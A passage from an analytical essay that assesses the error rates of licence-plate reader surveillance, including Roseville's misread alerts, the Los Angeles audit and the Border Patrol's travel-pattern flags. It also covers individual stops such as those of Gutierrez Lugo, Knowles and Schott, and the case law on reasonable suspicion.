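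| Maass and Lipton | 2.5 billion, 200 US agencies, 2016–17 | 0.5% |
| EFF | 840 million a year, 63 Californian agencies, 2018–19 | 0.05% |
| Stolmack, citing the State Auditor | 320 million, Los Angeles, 2020 | 0.1% |

All four rates are under 1%, so the ACLU's claim is cautious if it means scans that match a list. But the two EFF surveys differ tenfold, perhaps partly because of what the lists contain. The Maryland hits included minor registration problems. According to The Truth About Cars' *ACLU Says License Plate Scanning Widespread, With Few Controls On Collected Data* (2013), only 47 of every million plates scanned in Maryland had a potential link to car theft or a person wanted for a serious crime. If both Maryland figures describe the same scans, about 98% of the hits concerned something less serious.

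The Maryland affiliate said its 0.2% figure covered "any crime, wrongdoing, minor registration problem, or even suspicion of a problem". The national ACLU's current wording is so similar that the claim may predate both EFF surveys.

### Why a share of scans is not a base rate

These figures count a driver again each time a camera scans the car. EFF calculated that someone commuting by car to the centre of Tiburon, a small town near San Francisco, should expect about 1,124 scans a year, while a car thief who passes through once adds only one. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) found that alerts also repeat. The 50,183 alerts in two months involved only 5,911 different plates, partly because several patrol cars at one scene had scanned the same vehicle.

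Being on a list also doesn't make a driver guilty. EFF notes that the lists can include cars belonging to people under state supervision, such as sex offenders, who may have committed no new offence. And if a drug courier's car is properly registered and not stolen, its scans are among the 99.95% that match nothing, however often he drives his route.

With a base rate of 0.05%, the invented system's 90% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate give a precision of about 4%. This would be worthless as an estimate, because couriers could be ten times as common as listed cars or a tenth as common.

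The hit share also understates what police get from the data. Ryan Monaghan, Tiburon's police chief, told EFF that his officers use stored scans to investigate crimes reported later. A scan that matches nothing today may help solve a burglary next month, but EFF counts only matches made when the camera takes the picture.

### Roseville's wrong alerts

Police in Roseville, California, checked the accuracy of 1,427 alerts that Flock sent them in 2023 and 2024 about vehicles listed as stolen or used in a felony. They found that the software had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts, or about 1,013, leaving about 414 correct readings. Business Insider obtained the records, and Carscoops' *This City’s AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong 7 Out Of 10* is one of several articles that summarise them.

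Some headlines presented this as a claim about every plate the cameras read, such as Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* on the car website Jalopnik, put the share of plates read correctly at 29%. The audit covered only readings that triggered an alert. Misreads are overrepresented in that group because a correct reading of an ordinary car doesn't trigger one.

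A camera can read 99% of plates correctly and still send alerts that are mostly wrong. Suppose cameras take 1,000,000 readings, and 10 are of wanted cars. At 99% accuracy, practically all 10 produce correct alerts. The cameras also misread about 10,000 plates on ordinary cars. Most of those misreadings match no listed plate and trigger no alert. But if 1 in 400 matches a wanted plate, police receive 25 false alerts along with the 10 correct ones, and 71% of their alerts are misreads.

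These inputs are hypothetical, chosen to reproduce Roseville's result. For the same camera with the same chance of a false match, the share of alerts that are misreads depends heavily on how common wanted cars are in the traffic. If 47 cars in every million were wanted, as in the Maryland figure, 35% of alerts would be misreads. If 1,000 in every million were wanted, the share would fall to between 2% and 3%.

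The number of false alerts also depends on how closely two plates must match. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) quotes an explanation of one false alert, in which the wanted plate was "34 DTM" and the plate on the road was "34 10 DTM". Flock reports such partial matches at the request of police, who sometimes have only part of a plate at first. According to the same explanation, officers are trained to compare the two plates. A looser matching rule finds more wanted cars, but it also adds false alerts, even when the camera reads every character correctly.

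Flock told Business Insider that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions, according to Techdirt. The share of plates read without a mistake could be much lower. A standard Californian plate has seven characters, so if errors struck characters independently, a rate of 96% per character would mean that the cameras read only about 75% of plates correctly. If the errors all fell on a few blurred plates, the figure could be as high as 96%.

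Errors do seem to fall repeatedly on the same cars, so a city's average error rate doesn't show the risk to a particular driver. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong 71%* (2026) describes a driver whose plate the Roseville cameras misread at least six times, each time taking a 9 for an 8. A police supervisor joked about having memorised the number.

Flock blamed the way Roseville had set up its cameras. The city wanted them to photograph only the backs of vehicles, to avoid recording faces. Flock said the hardware was also older, and the cameras were higher and farther from traffic than it usually recommends. It said their performance had since improved significantly, but the police department disputed this.

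An unusual installation could well explain part of the problem in Roseville, but another California police report, quoted by Privacy SOS, describes the same problem. The operator judged "the vast majority" of hits to be false reads. That system had collected 263,430 records, and the report highlighted one crime they had helped solve, a car theft.

Roseville says its misreads led to no traffic stops or arrests because officers must verify a plate themselves before acting. The city still uses the cameras and credits them with solving crimes. According to Techdirt, officers also complained about missed readings, including at least two cases involving criminal suspects' vehicles. The 71% figure doesn't include those failures, which reduce sensitivity rather than precision. The alerts' precision was at most 29%, and may have been lower because a correctly read plate can still match an outdated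 entry.

### From 200 million misreadings to a few stops

Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, applies Flock's claim of 99% accuracy to its 20 billion monthly scans and concludes that the system makes 200 million mistakes a month. That total follows if the 99% refers to whole plates. If it refers to characters, the cameras would read about 93% of seven-character plates correctly, and the total would be nearly 1.4 billion. Flock has also claimed 93%, so the two figures may describe the same accuracy, one per character and the other per plate, though this is a guess.

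Few of these misreadings trigger an alert, let alone a stop. Roseville's 1,013 misread alerts over two years come to about 42 a month. TechSpot reports that Flock serves roughly 6,000 communities. If each received as many misread alerts as Roseville, the total would be about 250,000 a month, or one alert for every 800 of Hughes's 200 million mistakes. This is only a rough estimate, because one suburb with unusual cameras is a poor sample of the country.

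For a mistaken alert to lead to a stop, it must also reach an officer who is free to act on it and who fails to notice that the plate on the road differs from the one on the list. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General notes that officers miss alerts while out of the car or dealing with another incident, and sometimes cannot turn round safely to follow a vehicle. Los Angeles requires its officers to try to compare the plates before a stop, but TechSpot says that California does not. Techdirt asserts, without giving a count, that most places using Flock have no rule like Roseville's.

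### Correct readings, outdated lists

Comparing the plate with the alert doesn't catch errors in the list itself. The Los Angeles review covered August and September 2025, when the police department's cameras made 210,568,103 readings. It examined the outcomes of alerts from cameras inside about 1,500 patrol cars. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the system had read the plate correctly, but investigation showed that the car was not stolen.

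Over the same period, officers acting on these alerts recovered 337 stolen cars. They also made 74 arrests in 68 stops. In 46 of those stops they used high-risk tactics, which means calling for support and ordering people out of the vehicle, generally with weapons drawn.

If we count only the 337 recoveries and the 161 mistaken entries, about 32% of the alerts were wrong. That is much lower than Roseville's 71%, but it excludes misreads and relies on poor records. The software recorded "no action taken" whenever an officer didn't choose an outcome, and that was the recorded outcome for 4,575 of the 5,911 plates, about 77%. It also allowed only one outcome per alert, though officers at the same scene often entered different ones. The review's categories add up to more than 5,911 plates, so some must overlap.

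404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* and TechSpot both described the 161 cases as police stops of innocent people, but the review does not show that every case led to a stop. Officers could have cleared some of the cars without stopping anyone, for example by finding them parked or by calling the agency that had listed them. The police department attributed most of the errors to other agencies or owners who were slow to remove a plate after a car was recovered. The department let its Flock contract expire after the review.

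### The Institute for Justice's list of mistakes

The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) collected cases from media reports and court records, building on earlier tallies by CBS News and EFF. It found at least 27 cases since 2018, most of them since 2023. It counted only mistakes involving stationary cameras, which excludes errors by readers on patrol cars, such as those in the Los Angeles review. The list has since grown to 36 cases.

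In nearly two-thirds of the cases that the institute analysed, officers discovered the mistake only after pointing guns at innocent people. The share of all mistaken stops that involve guns is probably lower, because reporters are far more likely to cover a family held at gunpoint than a driver who got an apology after five minutes, and drivers are more likely to sue over it. The short descriptions in the longer list mention guns in 17 of the 36 entries, though some may omit them.

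About one-third of the mistakes were machine errors. The rest involved human error, such as entering the wrong plate or misinterpreting the system's results. In San Diego, police looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking searched by the car's appearance. Flock found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Police arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail. Perfect plate reading would not have prevented the arrests, because police had no plate number to search for.

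The list is also less uniform than a count of stops. Roseville's two years of wrong alerts count as one case, although none led to a stop. A Colorado driver whom police stopped repeatedly because of a single bad entry also counts as one case. The institute says its total is probably an undercount, perhaps by a wide margin.

Calculating an error rate from these cases would require the total number of stops that followed plate-reader alerts. The institute found only one place that regularly published such errors, Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of a data problem in at least a third of the stops prompted by a Flock alert. This figure is closer to what a driver would want to know than the misread counts are, because it is a share of stops. In 2025, Oak Park's oversight board found no evidence that the cameras had played a meaningful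 role in any local investigation, and the village ended its contract that August.

### The missing counts for pattern flags

None of these audits, datasets or accuracy claims includes a precision, a hit rate or a false-positive rate for pattern flags. According to the Los Angeles review, the system does not identify patterns and the department does not use plate data for predictive policing, so the review could not have produced such a figure. Flock's percentages are for reading plates and characters. The later counts leave open Stanley's July 2025 question about Flock's error rates, and the same question about the Border Patrol and Flock's competitor Rekor.

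Greenwood reports that Flock says its technology supported more than a million criminal investigations and incidents in 2025. More than 40% of the customers Flock surveyed said it had played a part in at least half of their area's stolen-car recoveries. These figures may well reflect a real benefit, but they don't separate pattern flags from hotlist alerts or count the drivers whom police investigated for nothing.

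A third or more of hotlist alerts can be wrong, but that doesn't establish that pattern flags are worse, even though they start without a report of a crime. Hotlist errors come from misread characters and stale records, and a pattern drawn from dozens of readings could survive one misread plate. The base-rate argument concerns a different error, in which every reading is correct but the driver is innocent. Roseville does provide a real example of the base-rate mechanism, since the cameras there scanned so many ordinary cars that their occasional misreads outnumbered the wanted cars.

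A hit rate for pattern-based stops would also need to be compared with the rate for ordinary stops. In the studies the ACLU cited in its post on traffic enforcement, under 1% of stops led to a contraband arrest. If 5% of a pattern programme's stops led to one, the programme would do at least five times as well as ordinary policing, but 19 of every 20 stops would still end without a contraband arrest.

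Such a comparison is fair only if both rates use the same denominator. If officers searched 4% of the drivers they stopped and found contraband in a quarter of those searches, their hit rate would be 25% per search but 1% per stop. A department could make a pattern programme look impressive by comparing its rate per search with the ordinary rate per stop. Comparing two rates per stop could also be misleading, because officers who know about a flag may search a larger share of the drivers they stop. They would then find contraband in more of their stops even if flagged drivers were no more likely to carry it than other drivers.

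## The stops the ACLU used as illustrations

Nobody has published a hit rate for pattern flags, so the ACLU's evidence that they lead police to innocent drivers comes from individual stops. Some of the cases in Stanley's October post are much better documented than others. Police and court records describe the stop of a furniture mover in Texas, but the only source for Grace Knowles's stop is her own account. A Californian woman's grandson told reporters that border agents had questioned her about casino visits. A man whom deputies stopped after a trip from Wisconsin to Michigan was already wanted on a warrant. A fifth driver, Alek Schott, took his case to a federal jury in Texas.

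### The Border Patrol's programme

The furniture mover and the grandmother both dealt with the Border Patrol or its parent agency, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and Stanley thinks Knowles may have too. Most of what outsiders know about the Border Patrol's system comes from an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in November 2025. AP reporters interviewed eight anonymous former officials with direct knowledge of the programme and read thousands of pages of court and government documents. They found that the programme began about a decade ago to fight smuggling and illegal activity at the border, and that its cameras now reach as far as Detroit. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program*, add that it has run under administrations of both parties.

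The agency draws on many more cameras than it owns. It often hides its own plate readers in traffic barrels. CBP did not subscribe to a commercial plate database when it assessed the readers' effect on privacy in 2017, but in 2020 the Border Patrol gained authority to use systems that private companies sell. For a time, it could search at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through Flock alone, though Flock told the Associated Press that it had paused its pilot programmes with CBP. Local police supply more readings from cameras bought with federal grants. The Border Patrol can also use a network that the Drug Enforcement Administration runs on what it calls "high-level drug and money trafficking corridors" (DEA, 2025).

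CBP's software compares these readings with hotlists and also looks for suspicious travel. The Associated Press reports that driving on backcountry roads, using a rental car, and making a short trip to the border region have led to stops. Analysts also look for routes that seem chosen to avoid a checkpoint. The software can flag an unusual "pattern of life" (the agency's term for a vehicle's habitual movements) for a person to inspect.

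The reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick return. Biometric Update's *Border Patrol’s monitoring of US drivers raises privacy concerns* traced the system through budget and privacy documents but found no privacy assessment devoted to it. The post on the ACLU of Maine's site acknowledges that "we know little" about what the agency considers suspicious or which algorithms it uses.

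Those definitions would flag very different groups of people. A fixed rule against short trips to the border would flag people who live nearby and go there every week. The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026) quotes Dave Maass, EFF's director of investigations, as saying that the cameras collect data mainly on people who live in the region. Comparing each vehicle with its own past movements would spare most of these residents but flag holidaymakers, because a road trip is a break from routine.

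When a vehicle draws suspicion, a federal agent may ask local police to stop it. The local officer finds a violation, such as speeding, tinted windows or an air freshener that blocks the view, and then questions the driver about the trip. Police also call this a "wall stop" because it walls off the federal tip from the official reason for the stop. The Associated Press obtained more than 70 pages of group chats from June and July 2025 in which Border Patrol agents and Texas officers exchanged tips about little more than quick trips to the border region and back. According to Biometric Update, local officers often do not know what prompted a request.

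One former official compared the programme to a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents used to develop in the field. If that is right, even people inside the agency may find it hard to say whether software or a person raised the suspicion. The algorithm picks out a route, an agent decides whether it looks suspicious, and the officer on the road may see only the agent's message.

### The furniture mover in Texas

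In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, about 100 miles from the Mexican border, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was driving a pickup and trailer south to Brownsville. He worked for a small firm that carries furniture, clothing and other belongings to families in Mexico, and he had packages from immigrant communities in South Carolina. The stated reason for the stop was driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. According to police and court records that the Associated Press reviewed, the Border Patrol had requested the stop and said the vehicle could contain contraband. The records also show officers used plate-reader data to question him about his route.

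Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, and the officer and Border Patrol agents found no contraband. The officer arrested him anyway, on suspicion of money laundering and organised criminal activity, because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped an attempt to seize the cash, the pickup and the trailer. The firm's owner estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees to clear his driver's name and get the trailer back.

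This is the best documented of the four cases. Records tie the stop to a federal request, and the account does not depend on the memory of the driver, who declined, through a lawyer, to comment. The Associated Press does not report whether the algorithm flagged the pickup or an agent noticed it on US Route 77, which the authorities watch closely for trafficking.

Stanley writes that the driver was carrying his own money, but in the original report the driver's supervisor said it came from customers, in communities where people are used to paying in cash. The supervisor's version illustrates the base-rate problem better, because a man who drives other people's cash towards Mexico is doing just what a courier for drug money does. The only difference is why the customers paid, and the police would have had to ask to find that out.

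The stop ended in an arrest and a seizure of cash, so a department that counted either one as a hit would also have recorded it at the time as a success for the travel pattern. Police do find drug money on the same road. *Task Force and Border Patrol Intercept Smuggling Attempt on Highway 77*, a news release carried by South Texas Community News, describes a July 2025 stop in which local agents working with the Border Patrol found $208,930 in taped bundles inside a hidden compartment. The compartment is much stronger evidence of smuggling than the cash, but officers can find one only by searching the car.

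### Grace Knowles's road trip

Everything public about Knowles's stop comes from what she told Stanley. She had left New Orleans that morning when an officer pulled her over and asked where she was coming from. He wanted proof that she had been in the city, so she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. He then relaxed and told her, "when I scanned your plate I could see you had suspicious travel patterns". She said she thought this was how he had worded it.

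The officer invited Knowles into his car to see the software. She describes a map of the United States with circles where cameras had recorded her, each of which opened a photograph of her plate. He told her he was an FBI special agent and talked about people his team had caught carrying large sums of money. She could not say whether he was a contractor on a trafficking project. Stanley does not name the officer or the software company, and he cites no ticket or police report. Greenwood retells the story as Knowles's account, without confirmation from police.

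Stanley infers from this that a surveillance system had judged her travel suspicious and that its judgement was the real reason for the stop. If she remembers correctly, her account is good evidence that the officer looked at her travel records. It is weaker evidence that software judged them suspicious, because the officer could have looked at a map of sightings and formed his own opinion. News reports differed on this point without noting the disagreement. Gil wrote that the system had flagged her plate, while according to TechSpot's *Police are pulling people over*, the agent ran the plate through a database and found her recent travels unusual.

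What she remembers fits at least three sequences of events. The software may have sent the officer a flag as she passed a camera. He may have noticed a car from another state, run its plate and found the results suspicious. Or he may have stopped her over the lane violation and opened the map afterwards. The third is a little less likely. He asked for proof of her visit to New Orleans early in the conversation and later said he had doubted her because the system showed no hits there, which suggests he had already seen the records. The word "scanned" fits both of the other two, since it could describe an officer's search or a roadside camera's reading.

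Officers do look up travel histories themselves. The DEA (2023) allows authorised users of its plate-reader network to query a particular plate during a traffic stop. In a case before the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2020), an officer explained that clicking on the video of a stop was the sound of his mouse as he checked the county's plate readers from his car. According to the post on the ACLU of Maine's site, logs that the ACLU of Massachusetts obtained show that police around the country regularly give "pattern of life" as their reason for searching Flock's data.

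If the officer looked Knowles up, the number of innocent drivers in her position depends on how many plates officers choose to run and what they think a courier's travel pattern looks like, not on an algorithm's false-positive rate. The ACLU could still object to the stop, but publishing the software's error rate would not answer that objection.

The officer took the absence of camera hits in New Orleans as a sign that the driver was lying, but the cameras had apparently missed her. This is the only one of his judgements that a reader can check, and it was mistaken. The error has nothing to do with base rates. An officer who treats missing records as evidence of lying will disbelieve truthful drivers wherever cameras are sparse.

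Even a full set of records may not show who or what raised the suspicion. Reason's *Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI-Powered Surveillance?* (2026) describes the stop of Seth Ferranti, a film-maker who had served 21 years in prison for distributing LSD. Sheriff's deputies in Nebraska stopped him in November 2024 for allegedly wobbling onto the hard shoulder, and they found more than 400 pounds of marijuana. His lawyers produced a plate-reader report showing that the local sheriff had been monitoring him that day. Joshua Windham, of the Institute for Justice, reviewed the report and said it was consistent with either an officer's look-up or a hotlist alert. He found it hard to tell from the records alone whether the stop was predictive policing, and Knowles's stop has left no public records to examine.

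### The grandmother and the casinos

The Californian case involved a border crossing rather than a traffic stop. Agents asked a lawful permanent resident who lives in the Imperial Valley about her trips to local casinos. When she asked whether there was something wrong with them, the agents replied that it just seemed suspicious. Fry and Johnson (2026) reported the case for CalMatters in February 2026, and The Markup, whose parent organisation is CalMatters, published it in March.

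The reporters heard this from her grandson, Sergio Ojeda, though Stanley's summary attributes the quotation to the woman herself. Ojeda is a community organiser, and EFF quotes him calling for an end to the hidden cameras in the area. His campaigning is some reason to be careful about the link to plate readers, though not to think he made up the conversation. He inferred that link, and the agents are not reported to have told her about it. The agents might have learned about the casinos from the cameras or from her answers at an earlier crossing. CBP did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

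The Markup reports a hidden reader outside one casino, the Golden Acorn in Campo, which makes the inference plausible, but it doesn't say that she ever went there. Stanley is suitably cautious and writes that the questions were "apparently based on her driving patterns". Border agents can question anyone who enters the country, with or without a flag, so the case is weak evidence about why police stop drivers on ordinary roads.

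### The trips between Wisconsin and Michigan

According to Stanley, police targeted a man in April 2025 because he drove back and forth between Wisconsin and Michigan. TechSpot goes further, saying they stopped him "simply" for doing so. The court records describe a different sequence. The original report, 404 Media's *Cops Used Flock to Track a Man Across State Lines*, says the man was wanted for bail jumping on domestic-violence charges. Wisconsin deputies used Flock's cameras to follow his car into Michigan and back a few hours later, then intercepted it.

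Cannabis Legalization News' *Flock Cameras Tracked a Driver to Michigan* reports separate reasons for the stop and the search. The deputies justified the stop with the outstanding warrant and a suspended registration. Tracking a wanted man's car is an older use of plate readers than flagging suspicious driving patterns. A deputy then reported smelling raw marijuana and searched the car after the driver refused consent.

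The complaint does say that he "travels to Michigan frequently", and it calls Michigan a known source of marijuana because the drug is legal there. 404 Media reads this as part of the justification for the search. Stanley has a fair point that police treated lawful trips as a sign of crime. But they wrote this about a man they were already following, and neither report suggests that software had flagged him.

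The deputies were also right about the marijuana. They reported finding about 8 grams and a receipt from a Michigan dispensary, and the man was found guilty of possession after the bail-jumping charge was dropped. That counts as a correct result for the travel pattern only if the crime sought was possession rather than trafficking. The details come from the deputies' own filing, and Cannabis Legalization News found no court ruling on whether the search was lawful, although a radio station's headline announced one.

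### How stops become public

Gutierrez Lugo's well-documented case is enough on its own to prove that police make stops at the request of agents who watch travel data. It also shows how much harm a mistaken stop can do. He was arrested and his employer paid $20,000, while Knowles was shaken but drove on. As with the Institute for Justice's list, the average harm is probably smaller than the published cases suggest.

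No collection of such cases can show what share of flagged drivers are innocent. Suppose police stop 10,000 flagged drivers in a year, and one in 1,000 of the innocent ones learns the reason and tells a reporter. If 92% of the drivers are innocent, about nine stories will appear. If 40% are innocent, most flags are right and the ACLU's prediction is wrong, but four stories will still appear. If one innocent driver in 500 speaks up under that second system, there will be eight stories, almost as many as for the system that is wrong 92% of the time. These rates are invented, though Schott made a similar guess when he told the Associated Press that he assumed there were a thousand people for every one who stood up to the police as he did.

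Most innocent drivers never find out why an officer stopped them. An officer who lets someone go with a warning about speeding doesn't have to mention a federal tip, and Knowles learned of her travel record only because the officer chose to show it to her. Drivers who face charges are more likely to find out, because their lawyers can demand records, as Ferranti's did. Court files may therefore contain a larger share of guilty drivers than there is among all drivers stopped, while news reports and civil-liberties websites tend to feature innocent ones.

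Some guilty drivers are missing from the record too. Former officials told the Associated Press that the Border Patrol tried to keep its plate readers out of court documents and police reports, and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about them. Police do announce large seizures, such as the one on Highway 77, but one at a time and often without explaining what led them to the car. Even a long list of seizures or of innocent drivers would not be enough to measure precision, because it would leave out the total number of stops.

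The closest thing to a hit rate comes from a former Border Patrol agent who worked on the programme in California. He told the Associated Press that it had an 85% success rate in finding contraband once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. If that were true of the whole programme, the ACLU's prediction would be wrong there. The patterns would also have to be extraordinarily informative. On a road where 1 driver in 100 carries contraband, 85% of flagged drivers would be carrying it only if the programme flagged smugglers at about 560 times the rate of other drivers. If 1 driver in 1,000 carried contraband, the ratio would have to be nearly 5,700.

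The figure more plausibly describes the stops he selected himself, perhaps with the help of other information, than everything the software flagged. The report omits the number of stops and how much contraband counted as a success. Another former official, from a different sector, said he knew of no successful interdiction based solely on plate patterns. Both men could be right if agents got good results only by combining the patterns with other information.

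Four days after the investigation appeared, Senator Edward Markey wrote to CBP to ask whether it had tested the accuracy of its algorithms, how many people it had flagged, how often the flags led to stops or arrests, and how many cases it later judged incorrect or unjustified (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). He set a deadline of 15 December 2025, and no reply appears to be public. The number of incorrect or unjustified cases would be essential, because a count of arrests alone would include Gutierrez Lugo's.

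## What court cases show about pattern-based stops

A driver who sues can make police hand over video and answer questions under oath, which reporters and senators usually cannot do. Defendants in drug cases have similar powers. Court papers are therefore a good source on what happened after a travel pattern drew police attention, though they cover very few drivers. Alek Schott sued a Texas county after deputies searched his truck and found nothing. In New York and Oklahoma, police who had examined drivers' travel records found drugs, and the drivers challenged the use of those records.

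### Alek Schott's trip to Carrizo Springs

Schott sells oilfield supplies. In March 2022 he drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs and returned the next day. According to Stanley, a federal fusion centre, which pools intelligence from several agencies, told local police that the trip was suspicious. Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) attributes the flag to AI-powered plate readers, but Stanley mentions only the alert, so an analyst may have picked out the trip. An oilfield supplies salesman could be expected to make that journey, because Houston is the centre of the US oil industry and Carrizo Springs is in one of the main oil-producing areas of Texas.

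On 16 March Joel Babb, a Bexar County sheriff's deputy, stopped Schott near San Antonio for allegedly drifting out of his lane. Babb had him sit in the patrol car and questioned him about his work and travel for about ten minutes. According to Schott's complaint, Babb then said that he stopped drivers to look for smuggling and didn't write traffic tickets. Schott refused to let him search the truck, so Babb called for a dog. Reason reports that in the body-camera footage, a reflection in the truck shows the handler gesturing upward, and the dog then puts its paws on the vehicle. The handler recorded this as an alert. Deputies searched the truck for 40 minutes and found nothing.

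Schott's own dashboard camera showed that he had not drifted, and Stanley writes that the deputy later admitted this. When Schott complained, the sheriff's internal affairs department told him to file a lawsuit. On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that the violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. Schott had to prove the policy or custom because US law does not make a county pay for every wrong its employees commit.

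The jury apparently awarded the driver $76, since Stanley links to an Ars Technica article whose URL contains the words "driver wins 76". The same number is in the title of Fox's Cato Institute post, *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause* (2026), so the jury may have awarded a dollar for each minute of the stop. Most drivers would put a much higher price on an hour in a patrol car. If $76 did cover the whole harm of a mistaken stop, 11 of them would cost $836, and few people would refuse to pay that to catch a courier.

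Schott's lawyers at the Institute for Justice say the county put thousands of other drivers through the same routine. The verdict supports the claim that there was a routine, but the jury did not have to count the stops or decide which of the other drivers were innocent. The closest thing to a hit rate is a remark in the complaint, which says Babb told Schott he had done his best to put everything back because "nine times out of ten, this is what happens".

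Taken literally, the deputy's remark implies a hit rate of 10% per search. But he was trying to console an annoyed driver, and he didn't say what counted as a find. He may also have been thinking of all his searches, including those that no alert had prompted.

Even so, the remark can be compared with what police find when they stop drivers without suspicion. In 1998 police in Indianapolis set up roadblocks to look for drugs and walked a dog around each car they stopped. According to the US Supreme Court in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), they stopped 1,161 vehicles and made 55 drug arrests, a rate of 4.7%. If Bexar County deputies searched half the drivers they stopped and found something in a tenth of those searches, 5% of their stops succeeded, barely more than at the roadblocks. If they searched everyone, 10% succeeded, about twice the roadblock rate. The comparison is rough,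 since Indianapolis chose its locations partly from crime statistics and counted arrests rather than searches that found something. The Court struck down the roadblocks despite these arrests because their main purpose was ordinary crime control.

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a properly trained dog's alert can give police probable cause, the higher standard they must meet to search a car without consent. The dog should have improved the deputies' odds of searching the right cars. But if a handler can prompt the alert, the dog doesn't rule anyone out, and deputies can search anyone they already suspect.

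### Why the lane drift mattered

If Schott had really drifted, Babb's motive would not have made the stop unlawful. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes officers in Washington, DC, noticed a vehicle waiting unusually long at a stop sign. It turned without signalling and sped off, and when they stopped it they saw crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The defendants argued that the traffic violations were only an excuse for the stop. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a real violation justifies a stop, whatever the officer's purpose.

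After *Whren*, the accuracy of a pattern flag has little bearing on whether the first few minutes of a stop are lawful. A flag that is wrong 99 times in 100 can lead to 100 lawful stops if each driver first breaks a traffic rule. Most drivers will break one if an officer follows them long enough.

A traffic violation justifies a stop only for as long as the officer needs to deal with it. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Court held that police may not prolong a completed traffic stop to wait for a dog unless they have reasonable suspicion of another crime. The delay in that case was seven or eight minutes. So even if an officer didn't need the flag to justify the stop, it may matter a great deal once he has written the warning, because holding the driver longer to investigate another crime requires reasonable suspicion.

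*United States v. Hensley* (1985) allows officers to act on another department's bulletin without knowing the reasons for it, but only if the issuing department had reasonable suspicion. In Schott's case, the question would be whether an overnight trip to Carrizo Springs gave the agency that sent the alert reasonable suspicion.

The verdict is slight evidence that the alert was not strong enough to justify the stop. Whether a stop is legal depends on the facts police had, not the reason they gave, so a strong enough alert could have won the case for the county even after its lane-drift explanation failed. But the county may never have made that argument, and Putman's summary of the verdict mentions no finding on it.

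### How improbable guilt can be

The leading case on suspicious travel, *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), predates plate readers. Drug agents stopped Andrew Sokolow at Honolulu airport after a trip to Miami. He had stayed there only 48 hours, although the flights there and back took about 20 hours. He had also paid $2,100 for tickets from a roll of $20 bills, checked no luggage, appeared nervous and travelled under a name that did not match his telephone listing. The agents found more than a kilogram of cocaine.

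The Supreme Court upheld the stop by seven votes to two. It acknowledged that each fact was consistent with innocent travel but held that together they amounted to reasonable suspicion. It said this standard requires considerably less than a preponderance of the evidence, which means proof that something is more likely than not. Police may therefore stop a driver who is probably innocent, so every stop could be lawful even if, as the ACLU predicts, most flagged drivers have done nothing wrong.

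The Court has never said how far below 50% the probability of wrongdoing can be and still justify a stop. In a 1982 survey by the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff, federal judges put reasonable suspicion at about 30% on average. Their answers have no legal force, but by that measure the invented system's precision of 8% would fall well short, while the 45% it reached after a good independent check would be more than enough.

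A flag adds nothing to suspicion only if it picks out guilty and innocent drivers at the same rate, so that its precision equals the base rate. If 1 driver in 1,000 is a courier, a flag with a precision of 0.2% doubles the probability that a driver is guilty, but 499 of every 500 flagged drivers are innocent. A judge is very unlikely to accept such a flag by itself as grounds for a stop. Over a wide range of precision, a flag is informative but too weak to justify a stop, so a vendor could truthfully say that its flags beat chance without showing that police may act on them.

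Courts usually deal with this problem without numbers, by asking how many innocent people fit the description. *Reid v. Georgia* (1980) involved a passenger who had arrived early in the morning from Fort Lauderdale, a city known for cocaine, with only a shoulder bag. He also seemed to be hiding that he had a companion. The Supreme Court held that this didn't justify a stop, because most of the facts described "a very large category of presumably innocent travelers". The Court was in effect making a base-rate argument. Schott's trip is closer to Reid's than to Sokolow's, since much of the oil trade between Houston and south Texas would fit the same description.

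The federal appeals court that covers Kansas and Colorado went further in *Vasquez v. Lewis* (2016). Kansas troopers had detained and searched a man driving alone from Colorado, partly because Colorado was a known source of marijuana, and they found nothing. The court held that a fact that would incriminate every resident of a state cannot support reasonable suspicion. It refused to let police rely on Colorado residency even though Colorado drivers may well have been somewhat more likely than others to carry marijuana.

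More details narrow the category, as they did for Sokolow, but only if police choose them in advance. If agents can count any behaviour as suspicious, the profile will eventually match everyone. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Sokolow*, cited cases in which agents had found it suspicious to leave a plane first, last or in the middle, and to hold a one-way or return ticket.

Software could do better here because a fixed rule cannot change after the stop begins, and an expert could test it on ordinary traffic. That advantage disappears if the vendor keeps the rule secret or if an officer decides what looks odd after reading the travel history.

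Courts sometimes consider measured rates when they review stops. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy checked a plate, learned that the owner's driving licence had been revoked and stopped the vehicle on the assumption that the owner was driving. The Supreme Court upheld the stop and cited a report that 75% of people with suspended or revoked licences keep driving. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), the judge found that at least 200,000 of 4.4 million street stops lacked reasonable suspicion, based on the reasons officers had written on their forms. Although 88% of the stops had ended without an arrest or a summons, she did not hold that a 12% success rate was unlawful in itself.

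### David Zayas and the search of 1.6 billion records

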